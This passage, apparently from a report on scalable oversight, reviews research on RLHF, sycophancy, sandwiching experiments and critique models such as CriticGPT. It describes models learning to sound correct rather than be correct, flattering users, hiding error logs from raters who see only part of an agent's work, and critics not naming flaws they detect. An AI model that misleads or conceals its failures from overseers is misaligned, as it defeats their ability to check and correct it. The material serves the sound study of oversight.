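However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reviewed the code and report, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, that it cut the passages so short during training that about 87% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward models were not given the passages. The model therefore could not learn to answer correctly, and the reward could not favour correct answers, so training could only improve how correct the answers sounded.

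With full passages, a newer Llama model and a few other changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original setup accuracy went from about 52% to about 50%. When Chandna and colleagues used the truncated passages with the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They reran only the version with the general reward model and did not repeat the human ratings. They also found that the length limit had cut off roughly a third of the programming problem descriptions. A tight limit on answer length may also have encouraged the dense code that raters found hard to read.

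The original researchers regard the missing passages as part of the design, since human judges in earlier work also lacked access to the full text. This argument is partly convincing for the reward model, because a lawyer who doesn't know the foreign law also can't base her vote on which of two accounts of liability is right. It is less convincing for the model being trained, which would normally be given the contract. The experiment therefore shows what can happen when neither model has access to the truth, but it provides little evidence of how often ordinary training has this effect.

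*Machine Bullshit* (2025), which doesn't depend on that code, found that reinforcement learning from human feedback raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%. On one of the benchmarks, the training also substantially increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims, and true but misleading statements.

### Agreement as a shortcut

Sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they already believe or want to hear, is one of the easiest ways to exploit a rater because people tend to find agreement convincing. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found it in five AI assistants across four kinds of writing task. They also found that responses in the preference data used for training were more likely to be preferred if they matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred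 a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one, and selecting answers with a reward model sometimes made them less truthful.

Raters are probably not the only cause of sycophancy. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models from five families, taken from different stages of training. Models that had only learned to predict text rarely abandoned a stated answer when a user objected. Every version with further training did abandon answers, and when the objection named an alternative, most gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. The further training begins with imitating demonstrations, so some of this sycophancy seems to appear before any rater compares answers. Yao and colleagues also found a second form of sycophancy with a different origin, so fixing the ratings alone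 may not remove the problem.

In April 2025, the same weakness appeared in a widely used product when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their doubtful ideas. OpenAI started to withdraw the update within days. It later blamed a combination of changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, for weakening the reward that had kept sycophancy in check. Automatic tests and a small user trial had looked good before the release, although some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on users' feedback has misled people in real products, but they distinguish it from training on the ratings of paid annotators, who have less reason to enjoy flattery aimed at a stranger.

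### Raters who see only part of what happened

Raters can also reward the wrong behaviour even when their reasoning is sound. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang et al., 2024) analyses agents whose raters see only some of what the agent did. In one example, an agent installs software and the rater sees the log. A failed command produces an error message in the log, but the agent can add an instruction that discards the message.

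Suppose that the rater gives 5 points for a success and −5 for a failure. A visible failure gets −5. If the agent hides the error, the rater sees an empty log and has to guess. A rater who thinks there is a probability h that an empty log conceals a failure will give, on average,

5(1 − h) − 5h = 5 − 10h.

This is higher than −5 for every h below 1. If h is 0.2, the hidden failure gets 3 points, so training rewards hiding errors even when the rater is somewhat suspicious. An honest success with an empty log also gets only 3 points. A more careful rater with the same log would face the same problem. Showing the rater the commands as well as the log is the more direct remedy.

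Something similar happens in document work. A person who reads a model's summary of its research sees the sources the model cites, but not the ones it found and left out.

### Training a model to be easy to check

If models can learn to fool a weak checker, perhaps they can also learn to write answers that it can verify. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tested this at OpenAI on school maths problems.

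They trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct. They also trained a larger model, the prover, in two roles, rewarding the "helpful" prover for correct solutions that the verifier accepted and the "sneaky" prover for wrong solutions that it accepted. They then trained the verifier on the new solutions and repeated the process, so that tricks that worked in one round were less likely to work in the next. Training with debate has a similar aim, and uses a second model to argue against the first.

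During training, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. As training went on, people with limited time also got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, but worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, which had been optimised to deceive a model rather than a person.

A model trained only to get the right answer solved more problems than the helpful prover, but people found its solutions harder to check. Whether easier checking is worth the lost accuracy depends on the use. A company that can test every answer automatically has little reason to give up accuracy, but one whose lawyer has to approve each summary might gain more from the errors she catches than it loses in accuracy. Wen, Qiu and colleagues suggest using the helpful prover's kind of training on automated researchers if their methods become too hard for people to follow, but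 they have not tried it.

The technique also relies on knowing which solutions are correct, both to train the verifier and to decide which prover to reward. The helpful and sneaky provers differ only in whether training rewards them for correct or incorrect solutions. If the answer key contained the wrong reading of the liability clause, training would reward the helpful prover for arguing as clearly as possible for that reading.

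## What is a sandwiching experiment, and what have such experiments shown?

Kirchner and colleagues could tell whether people had become better at checking solutions because every maths problem in their study had a known answer. Any test of a supervision method needs such ground truth, because otherwise a rater who has only become more confident can look like one who has improved. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, proposed a way to run these tests. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. The ordinary people supervise the model without help from the experts, who check the result at the end. Cotra called this sandwiching because the model's ability lies between those of the two groups.

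The company with the supply contract could run a sandwiching experiment. Managers with no legal training would try to get reliable summaries from the model, and a specialist in the foreign law would then grade the summaries. The managers know less law than the model, which is the position the specialist will be in once a model knows more than she does. For now, she can catch the managers' mistakes.

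### The full design and its simplified version

Bowman and colleagues turned the proposal into a formal design in 2022. It has three roles:

- The non-experts know what they want from the task and try in good faith to get it, but they lack knowledge or skills that they would need to do the task or check the result.
- The model has most of that knowledge and skill, but it doesn't perform reliably when someone simply asks it to do the task.
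- The experts can judge the task well. Their own supervision of the model sets the standard that the non-experts try to reach.

In what Bowman and colleagues call the inner loop, the non-experts question the model, change its instructions or train it until they are convinced it works. The experts then compare it with a model trained under their own careful supervision. In the outer loop, researchers use the experts' verdict to improve the supervision method, then repeat the inner loop. The goal is a method that works on the first attempt, on many tasks and with increasingly able models, because no expert verdict will be available when a model outperforms every expert.

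The experts must therefore stay out of the inner loop, and the non-experts may not use anything experts have already written. Cotra's example was medical advice from GPT-3, which had memorised more medical research than any one doctor knows, along with outdated studies and uninformed social media posts. People with no medical training might ask it about the same problem in many different ways and accept only the advice that it gave consistently and for plausible reasons. Doctors would then check how often the accepted advice was bad. If the participants had consulted a medical textbook, the experiment would reveal little about what to do when no textbook has the answer.

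Bowman and colleagues relaxed the design in two ways. First, they kept the model fixed, so participants could talk to it but not train it. They argue that success under this restriction is nearly as informative, since a developer could later train the model on the answers people reached with its help. Second, they used an answer key in place of experts. This saves a lot of expert time, but it limits the experiment to questions with one right answer and makes it harder to measure how well the model could have done under expert supervision.

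### People with a chatbot

Ten contractors took part, five on each of two tasks. One group answered multiple-choice questions from the MMLU exam, and the other answered questions from QuALITY, a reading test based on stories of about 5,000 words. A story takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had only five minutes per question. The time limit made them non-experts on a task they could otherwise have done well.

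Each person answered 100 questions with the help of a chat assistant built on a 52-billion-parameter model, and then a different 100 without it. They could ask the assistant anything and restart the conversation, which cleared its record of earlier replies.

| | MMLU | Timed QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best of 20 written-out chains of reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
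| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, votes combined | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

On both tasks, people using the model scored about ten points higher than the model's best result. They had learned to trust its facts but not its arithmetic or its long chains of reasoning. Some asked about each option as a separate true-or-false question, restarting the conversation before each one, and looked for contradictions. With the stories, many people asked the model for a quotation that contained the answer and then found it in the text.

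The table leaves out one person from each group because the two scored 84% and 89% without help, better than the model, and so didn't fit the role of non-expert. Including them would raise the unaided averages to about 63% on MMLU and 57% on QuALITY. Excluding them is consistent with the design, but Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that it makes cases where the model fails to help harder to observe.

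Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, so that they could learn which strategies worked. This feedback probably did little to raise their scores, since accuracy rose by only 0.7 points on average between the first and second halves. But it removed one of the main difficulties of supervision, which is deciding without feedback whether a method is reliable enough to use.

The participants' confidence could not have replaced the feedback either. Access to the model raised average confidence from 54% to 80% on MMLU and from 38% to 75% on QuALITY. On MMLU, the combined votes reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of the 100 questions, and 19% of those answers were wrong. A supervisor who double-checked only the less confident answers would therefore have missed about 16 of the group's 22 errors.

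### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

Bowman and colleagues suggested that cross-examining the model contributed to the gains. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, went back to the transcripts and found a pattern that doesn't fit this explanation well. On MMLU, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before a correct answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and each extra message was associated with 7% lower odds of a correct answer. A replication with a stronger model showed a larger gap (3.6 messages against 5.8). Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the others.

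A rough calculation shows how far this strategy could go. Suppose a person knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses among four options on the rest. Their accuracy alone is k + (1 − k)/4, so a score of 57.2% implies that k is about 0.43. If they defer to the model instead of guessing, their accuracy becomes

k + (1 − k)m,

where m is the model's accuracy on the questions they don't know. If m equals the model's overall score of 57.2%, the result is 75.6%, and the assisted participants actually scored 75.4%. The match is partly luck, because the model is probably less accurate than usual on questions that people also find hard. But it shows that people could have achieved the whole gain on MMLU without any skill at judging the model's answers.

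We can't tell from the transcripts what people contributed. They presumably asked more about harder questions, so long conversations would go with wrong answers even if each message helped. If people raised the scores by supplying knowledge the model lacked, the gain will shrink as models improve, because people will have less to add. Bowman and colleagues took the higher scores as initial evidence that the model was misaligned, with knowledge it didn't use when asked directly. That evidence would be weaker if people supplied the knowledge, because the model may never have had it.

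The QuALITY result is more encouraging. Participants couldn't read a whole story in five minutes, so they had few answers of their own to rely on. Recchia and colleagues found no link between accuracy and the number of messages. But participants did have the text, and could check a quotation in it within seconds.

### Doing worse than the model

Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment in which prior knowledge would help little. They recruited 192 people online and gave each person four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants first gave their own estimate, then questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked and answered again. Their instructions included the strategies that Bowman and colleagues' participants had found useful. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's direct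 answer was right on exactly three of each person's four.

Accuracy rose from 55% before the conversation to 71% after it. A person who simply accepted the model's direct answers would have scored 75%, and the difference was statistically significant.

The participants were less accurate than the model's direct answers because they introduced more errors than they corrected. The direct answers were wrong on 192 questions, and the participants got 72 of these right. But their overall accuracy of 71% means that they also got about 100 of the other 576 questions wrong, where the direct answers were right.

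Let a be the model's accuracy, h the share of its errors that people correct, and f the share of its right answers that they wrongly abandon. With two possible answers, their accuracy is

a(1 − f) + (1 − a)h,

which is higher than a only if h/f > a/(1 − a). People who supervise a model that is right 75% of the time have to be three times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one. At 90% the ratio is 9, and at 99% it is 99. In this experiment h was about 38% and f about 18%, a ratio of roughly 2. Deferring to the model is therefore the baseline that a supervision method has to beat, and the baseline rises as models improve.

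Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers before questioning it. They scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others. The arguments did not significantly affect how much accuracy improved overall, but an analysis the researchers had not planned found that they helped on the questions where the model was wrong. The group with arguments also gave less accurate probabilities, probably because the others trusted the model more and it was usually right.

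Catching the model's errors also matters, however. Someone who always defers to the model scores 75% here but catches none of its errors, and training the model on their labels would teach it nothing new. For supervision, correcting 38% of the errors may be worth some false alarms, especially if an expert can review every disagreement. Those corrections are worth much less if the labels go straight into training.

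### Research that confirms the wrong answer

The participants in that experiment had no outside sources and spent only about seven minutes on each question. Recchia and colleagues therefore gave 106 freelancers better conditions. Over several weeks, each freelancer answered 48 questions on the same kinds of topics. For each question, they gave an initial probability, read GPT-4's answer and explanation, updated the probability, researched the question online for about 20 minutes without AI tools, and gave a final probability. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right, and it was right on 36 of the 48 questions.

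Half of the freelancers also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to check its answer. The list didn't help, as those who had it scored 73% and the others 74%. In the first wave of 67 people, the group with the list did significantly worse. The difference disappeared in the second wave, after the researchers changed the instructions and added a $15 bonus per correct answer. Experts later reviewed the lists for the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong, and judged only 39% of the suggestions likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

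Even with the bonus, online research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer when it was right and, to a lesser degree, when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), the conference version of the paper, adds the participants' own explanations. One had found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the answer must be correct. That conclusion would be reasonable if twenty minutes of searching could be expected to turn up the error, but in surgery or the law of evidence that was often too little time.

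Another ten people answered the same questions using web search but not GPT-4's answers. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the model's answers, and two scored only 50% and 58%. Among people who saw GPT-4's answers but not the list, the standard deviation was 4 points, or about two questions out of 48. This suggests that seeing the answers moved people's scores towards the model's, helping the weakest participants and holding back the best. But the researchers didn't assign the ten at random, and a group that small can easily include two unusually good people.

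Recchia and colleagues also tried to teach models to work like the best participants, which comes closer to the full sandwiching design. They trained GPT-4o on 72 records of research by the two top scorers, but it did no better than when they simply asked it the questions. With GPT-3.5, they put a participant's conversation in the prompt and told the model to imitate that person's strategy on new questions. No conversation raised the model's accuracy from 75% to the target of 85%. The best of 192 attempts reached 84.9%, but the top score from that many attempts will be high partly by chance.

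These results don't show that this kind of supervision is hopeless. Recchia and colleagues tested simple methods on two-option questions, and they say their findings reveal little about scalable oversight in general. But they knew of no published test with human judges and a leading model as the adviser in which a method had beaten open consultancy. In open consultancy, the model argues for the answer it prefers. Practical supervision often resembles this, because a rater usually knows the model's answer before checking it. The lawyer, for instance, reads the summary before opening the contract.

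### What 106 earlier experiments found

Psychologists and computer scientists studied teams of people and AI systems long before anyone ran a sandwiching experiment. As Recchia and colleagues report, a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 experiments on such teams from 2020 to 2023. On average, the teams did significantly worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Compared with that same baseline, teams tended to do worse on tasks that involved making a decision and better on tasks that involved creating something.

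People and AI systems working together usually did better than either alone when the people were better to begin with, but worse than the system alone when the system was better. Scalable oversight is concerned with cases where the system is better. In Bowman and colleagues' MMLU test, people scored the same as the model did when questioned directly, which helps explain why each could add something to the other, whereas in Recchia and colleagues' chat experiment the model began 20 points ahead.

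Many of these experiments used systems far less capable than today's models, and the experiments from 2022 and 2023 no longer showed a clear average loss. Being able to question the system may help too. Bowman and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Bansal and others in which fixed explanations made people trust an AI system too much, which harmed the team's performance. Teams in that study also did worse when people saw the system's answer before trying the problem themselves. The freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' experiment recorded their own estimate first but still drifted towards GPT-4's wrong answers, perhaps because a quick estimate doesn't have the same effect as a serious attempt.

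### Asking people what they want

In all these experiments, people tried to find out whether an answer was true. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) applies the sandwich design to an open-ended task in which the user can't say precisely what they want. Someone without technical training asks for a website in a single sentence, such as "I want to build a recipe-sharing platform". The model has to write a product requirements document, which sets out what the site must do.

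Zhou and colleagues' system divides the job into a tree of small decisions. At each branch, the user chooses or ranks a few options, or replies that they don't care or don't know. The system summarises these choices, uses them to revise the remaining branches, and writes the document when it has covered every branch.

To score the results, the researchers reconstructed requirements documents for real websites and treated each one as the user's true wishes. The score is the share of those requirements that the model's document satisfies. The table gives the average scores across 37 websites.

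| Model writing the document | Coding tool that asks no questions | Free conversation | Tree of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

The paper's headline figure, a 54% improvement, is Gemini's rise from 0.359 with free conversation to 0.554. But free conversation had worked unusually badly with Gemini. Gemini's gain over the coding tool was 19%, and Claude's was under 4%. The overall scores also fit poorly with the scores for the document's five parts. A plain average of the parts puts Gemini's gain over free conversation at 31%.

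A larger problem is that almost no people were involved. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, simulated the user, and a version of Qwen3 judged the documents. One real non-expert tried the system on ten cases, and the scores rose with the number of decisions. The simulated user had the target document in its instructions, so a method that asked enough sensible questions was bound to recover much of it. A real person may have no view on how a site should handle failed payments until the site is running. The experiment therefore tests how well a system can draw out preferences the user already has, not whether a non-expert can notice that a specification is wrong.

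Unlike Bowman and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues also trained the model that asks the questions. When they rewarded it only for avoiding questions that the simulated user answered with "don't care", the average score rose slightly, from 0.527 to 0.536. When they added rewards based on the target document, the score reached 0.559, but these rewards break the rule of the full design because they bring the expert standard into training.

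### Where the design reaches its limits

Sandwiching requires someone who is still better than the model. Once professionals prefer the model's documents to their colleagues' work, as they do on GDPval, they are no longer an obvious choice for the upper layer. Researchers can work around this for a time by weakening the participants, restricting their time or information. In the timed QuALITY test, the standard came from similar people who had no time limit. A company could give one lawyer ten minutes with a contract and compare her verdict with that of a team that had spent two weeks on it. This works even if nobody could have written the model's summary, as long as extra time or access to more documents leads to the truth.

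*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes a way to evaluate models on tasks beyond any single expert. It uses complementary labels, which mark one answer as wrong without identifying the right one. For example, a heart specialist might be able to rule out one of four diagnoses but have no opinion on the other three. In the simplest case, experts rule out one of the three wrong options at random. A model with accuracy a then gives the excluded answer with probability (1 − a)/3. If it does so on 5% of the questions, its estimated accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.05 = 85%. But if experts mostly exclude obviously wrong options, the model will rarely choose them and the estimate will be too high.

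Most sandwiching experiments test whether people can get correct answers from a model that lacks knowledge, which is easier than getting them from one that deceives people. Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations after which participants answered correctly even though the model's direct answer was wrong. In 20, the model switched to supporting the right answer. In another 40, participants caught the model contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from its replies, or both. A deceptive model, or one whose false beliefs were consistent with each other, would give participants fewer contradictions to find. Researchers can make the test harder by instructing or training a model to argue for a wrong answer, as they do in debate experiments.

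Multiple-choice questions also make supervision easier than it is in practice. Bowman and colleagues' participants could test each option separately because they knew that one of the four was right. A manager reading a contract summary has no such list, and if the summary leaves out the renewal clause, nothing on the page shows that it is missing. Even a rater who understands nothing will also get some multiple-choice questions right by guessing. Zhou and colleagues' task avoids this problem, but they needed a model to judge most of the results.

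These experiments also don't show whether human oversight works at a large scale. People spent between five and twenty minutes on a single question, and Bodkin and colleagues knew of no research on extending oversight to very large amounts of AI output, such as the code and experiments that automated researchers produce.

### Replacing the people with weaker models

Experiments with people are slow because a supervision method can take many rounds of piloting, each item can occupy a participant for tens of minutes, and the study often takes weeks to set up. In artificial sandwiching, a weaker language model takes the place of the non-expert, so researchers can try a new method in a few hours. For example, a small model might judge a debate between two larger ones, or a model that can read only short texts might question another that has read a whole book. Burns and colleagues' experiments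 on weak-to-strong generalisation use a similar design.

If a weak model takes the human's place and differs from the stronger model only in ability, with no conflict of aims, it does best by asking the stronger model for the answer and accepting it. The experiment would then reward deference again. Researchers therefore have to build in a conflict, for example by assigning the stronger model a wrong answer to defend. In chess, they could have a strong program advise a weak one and occasionally recommend a losing move. The result then depends on how closely the artificial conflict resembles the ways real models go wrong. A weak model also doesn't make the same mistakes as a tired or trusting person, and using one gives researchers no practice in recruiting and instructing human raters.

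Comparing experiments that use weak models as judges with experiments that use people can show how far to trust the results from model judges. Kenton and others used model judges in 2024. According to Recchia and colleagues, these judges were no more accurate overall when they saw arguments for both sides than when they saw only the stronger model's case for its preferred answer, but seeing both sides did help when that answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues found the same pattern in their human participants. When the preferred answer was right, however, seeing both sides made the model judges less accurate but not the people.

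## Do model-written critiques help people find errors?

The freelancers who checked GPT-4's answers online gained nothing from a list of questions to research. Critique assistance is more specific. A model lists possible flaws in the output, and raters can confirm or reject each one. People who get such a list find more flaws, including real ones they would have missed. Most of the evidence comes from short texts and short programs, where a rater can look up the passage that a critique refers to.

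### How critique assistance works

1. A model produces an output, such as a summary of the supply contract.
2. A critic, which may be a second copy of the same model, lists possible flaws and says where each one is.
3. The rater checks each item, discards the false ones and rates the output.
4. The developer trains the first model on these ratings. The rater's verdicts on the listed flaws show which critiques were useful, and the developer trains the critic on those.

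The method assumes that confirming a flaw is easier than finding it, as it was for the lawyer once she had the two clause numbers.

The earlier example of 1,000 outputs, 100 of them with a serious error, shows how much depends on this assumption. The novice caught 40% of the errors and wrongly rejected 10% of the sound outputs. Suppose a critic now flags 60% of the faulty outputs and, by mistake, 20% of the sound ones, and the novice also rejects any output when he accepts the critic's flag. If he catches a share h of the errors alone, the critic flags a share c and he accepts a share v of the correct flags, the share of errors caught is

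1 − (1 − h)(1 − cv),

provided that the critic is as likely to flag the errors he misses as the ones he catches.

| | Errors approved (of 100) | Sound outputs rejected (of 900) | Errors among approved outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 60 | 90 | 6.9% |
| Novice accepts 90% of correct flags and 10% of false ones | 28 | 106 | 3.4% |
| Novice can't check flags and accepts half of them at random | 42 | 171 | 5.4% |
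| Novice checks flags well, but the critic flags only errors he would have caught anyway | 60 | 106 | 7.0% |

In the third row, the novice's checking adds nothing. The result improves only because the critic flags faulty outputs more often than sound ones, and 81 more sound outputs are wrongly rejected. In the last row, the critic is fairly accurate and the checker is competent, but the only change is a few extra false alarms.

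### Planted flaws in summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) ran the first large test of the idea at OpenAI. They trained models to write and criticise summaries of one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting. Raters listed as many flaws as they could in three kinds of summary: one by the model, one by a person, and one in which the same person had deliberately hidden a flaw. Half the raters also saw up to eight critiques from the model and its estimate of how helpful each one was.

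Raters who saw model-written critiques listed about 50% more flaws and took only slightly longer. They found something wrong with 78% of the model's summaries, compared with 54% without critiques, and gave the summaries an average rating of 4.9 out of 7, compared with 5.6 without critiques.

Raters who saw model-written critiques may have listed more flaws only because they accepted bad criticisms. The deliberately misleading summaries allow a better test, because their writers knew what was wrong with them. Raters found the planted flaw 27% of the time without critiques and 45% with them, so they still missed more than half of the planted flaws even with help. The standard error on each figure is about five percentage points. The writers judged 71% of the assisted raters' criticisms valid, compared with 73% for unassisted raters, so the extra criticisms were about as accurate as the rest.

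Most of the assisted raters' criticisms came from the model's list. They took about as many from it as unassisted raters found in total, so they must have written only about half as many of their own. The list may have covered what they would have said anyway, or they may have searched less once they had it. If they searched less, they would be more likely than unassisted raters to miss a flaw that isn't on the list.

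Saunders and colleagues measured how many flaws people found because this seemed the easiest effect to detect. They had first asked raters to compare two answers, as preference training requires, but found that harder to work with. Most of the extra flaws that raters found with the help of critiques were minor, though some were more serious.

### Flaws that a model recognises but does not name

A critic is useful only if it tells the rater what it has noticed. To measure how much it leaves out, Saunders and colleagues compared three abilities of the same model: generating answers (G), discriminating between flawed and sound answers (D), and writing critiques that a person can confirm (C). The model wrote two answers to each question, and the researchers measured the quality of

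- G: one of the two answers, chosen at random
- D: the answer that the model itself thought less likely to contain a flaw
- C: the answer with the less serious flaw, going by the model's critiques and a person's judgment of them.

The gaps are the differences between these measurements:

GD gap = D − G,

GC gap = C − G,

CD gap = D − C.

For example, suppose quality is the win rate against one of the two answers picked at random. G is then 50%. Always choosing the better answer would give 75%, because half the time the chosen answer is compared with itself, which counts as half a win. If D is 65% and C is 58%, the GC gap is 8 points and the CD gap is 7, so critiques convey only about half of what the model can detect about the answers' quality.

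Critique assistance fails when the CD gap is large, meaning that the model can detect errors its critiques don't point out. Suppose the model can tell that the summary's reassuring account of the liability clause is probably wrong, but its critique mentions only a clumsy sentence. The lawyer checks that sentence and approves the summary, and training on her approval makes summaries with this kind of error more common. This happens whether the model couldn't explain the problem or had learned not to mention it.

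In the experiments, the GD and GC gaps were positive except on tasks the models couldn't do at all, so both discrimination and critiques helped to select better answers. The CD gap was positive for summaries and a logic puzzle, and negative for addition and reading questions. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques of summaries, even of their own, which were harder to fault, but the gap between their critiques and their ability to discriminate stayed about the same.

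The CD gap measures more than withheld knowledge. A model might mark an answer down because it recognises the style of a careless writer, without knowing of any particular flaw. The gap can also be negative, because the model can suggest a flaw it is unsure about and a person will reject the suggestion if it is wrong.

### CriticGPT

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) later trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that comments on Python code written by ChatGPT. Training a critic requires people to judge critiques, and they may be unable to check an obscure claim or notice a bug that the critic missed. McAleese and colleagues therefore paid contractors to add subtle bugs to ChatGPT's code and describe each bug as if they had found it in a review. The contractors were also supposed to check that an existing critic missed the bug at least once in three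 attempts. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, knowing which bug the critiques should mention. A reward model learned from these rankings, and reinforcement learning trained the critic to score well on it. Critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse.

The human reviewers in the comparison had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both found far more of the inserted bugs than they did. Raters preferred the models' critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time on code with inserted bugs. On code with ChatGPT's own mistakes, they preferred CriticGPT's critique 63% of the time. McAleese and colleagues think the human reviewers did worse mostly because they wrote shorter reviews, and to a lesser extent because they didn't know particular software libraries. They also expect some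 people could beat the models.

Both sets of bugs leave out the errors that matter most for supervision, the ones that models make on their own and people overlook. The inserted bugs were hard to find, but people had made them. The natural bugs were real model errors, but each was in the set because a rater had already caught it.

CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist and complained about trivial matters, less often than ChatGPT but much more often than people. Longer critiques catch more real bugs and contain more false ones. To control this, the researchers generated 28 candidate critiques for each program and kept the one with the highest value of

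reward model's score + λ × number of passages flagged.

Raising λ favours longer critiques. McAleese and colleagues don't know which value would be best for training.

Human reviewers then worked from CriticGPT's draft, deleting or editing its comments and adding their own. Their reviews were about as complete as CriticGPT's and more complete than those of people working alone. They contained fewer false or trivial complaints than CriticGPT's reviews but more than the unaided ones. No setting of λ let CriticGPT match these human-AI teams on both completeness and accuracy, so the people did improve the reviews, mainly by removing bad comments and less often by adding new ones.

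CriticGPT also reviewed answers from ChatGPT's training data that a rater had called "flawless", most of which weren't code. When it reported a problem, a second rater saw the critique and reviewed the answer. In 24% of these cases, the second rater agreed that the answer had a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without critiques, second raters rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time. Selection may explain part of the difference, since the raters with critiques saw only answers that CriticGPT had flagged.

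McAleese and colleagues did not test whether a model trained on the assisted ratings writes better code, because that would have been too expensive. They assume that catching more bugs gives better training data, but warn that critics could introduce consistent biases that collecting more ratings would not remove.

### A code reviewer in daily use

By late 2025, OpenAI was using a critic on real software at a large scale. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes a reviewer, trained as part of the company's Codex coding models, that comments on pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared code base. Unlike CriticGPT, which saw only a question and an answer, this reviewer can search the whole code base and run programs. GPT-5 found more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it had these abilities.

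They designed the reviewer to make few false complaints, even if it then misses more bugs, because programmers stop using a tool that wastes their time. A comment is worth making if

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

is positive. Suppose a real bug would cost an hour, checking the comment takes five minutes and a false alarm wastes ten more. The comment is worth making if it has more than a 21% chance of being right. If the problem would cost only six minutes, the comment has to be at least 94% certain. When training a model to write code, the priorities are reversed and an over-sensitive critic is acceptable.

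As of October 2025, the reviewer handled more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI. Inside the company, programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments, often with Codex's help. More than 80% of the reactions users left on its comments were positive. These figures are good evidence that many of the comments are useful. But a programmer may change code that was already correct, and the figures don't measure how many bugs the reviewer missed. Trębacz and colleagues also report fewer later bug fixes to approved code, which would be better evidence of fewer missed bugs, but they give no number.

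### Critics for long agent tasks

An agent that works for hours leaves a long record of messages, commands and results, which may take a person hours to read. For *Counsel*, Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) had open-weight models criticise each step of agents doing customer service and data analysis. Three data scientists, each with more than ten years' experience, then checked the flagged steps. They agreed with the best critic about where the error was for roughly 88% of its flags, but agreed with its explanation for only about 65%. A flag with a poor explanation can still help someone who can work out the error from its location, but probably not someone who can't.

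The data scientists spent 20 to 30 minutes on each record even though the critic had already flagged the suspicious steps. They did not look for errors that every critic had missed, so the study shows how often flags are right but not how many errors went unflagged.

Agents can also act on critiques without a person filtering them. *Opera* (2026) tested a critic that gives coding agents notes while they work. With the notes, the agents solved some tasks that they had never solved alone, but failed others that they had always solved. Both effects were more common with stronger models, possibly because they follow the notes more readily. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) found that critiques from a weaker model can improve a stronger model's answers, which is encouraging for supervision. But on one task, using the worst critiques removed the benefit, and with 16 attempts per question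 the strong model did slightly worse than it did without critiques.

### Dividing the work between people and models

A developer can send people only the items where the model is likely to be wrong, instead of helping them with every item. Jain and colleagues tested this with the Gemini sentences on which their AI system had been more accurate overall than individual raters. They ran the system 50 times on each sentence, took its most common verdict, and used the share of runs that gave that verdict as its confidence. People rated a sentence only if that share was 62% or lower.

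This method sent 280 of the 1,918 sentences to people. On these, the AI system was right 60.5% of the time, and the majority vote of several raters was right 71.3% of the time. Overall accuracy therefore rose by about 1.6 percentage points ((280/1,918) × 10.8), from the AI system's 87.7% to 89.3%. Jain and colleagues call this human-AI complementarity, meaning the combination does better than either part alone. It requires the system's confidence to reliably indicate its accuracy, and people to stay fairly accurate where the system makes more errors.

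They then gave different groups of raters different parts of the AI system's output to help with the difficult sentences. The table separates sentences the system judged correctly from those it got wrong.

| What raters saw | Their accuracy when the system was right | Their accuracy when the system was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
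| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% (no clear change) |
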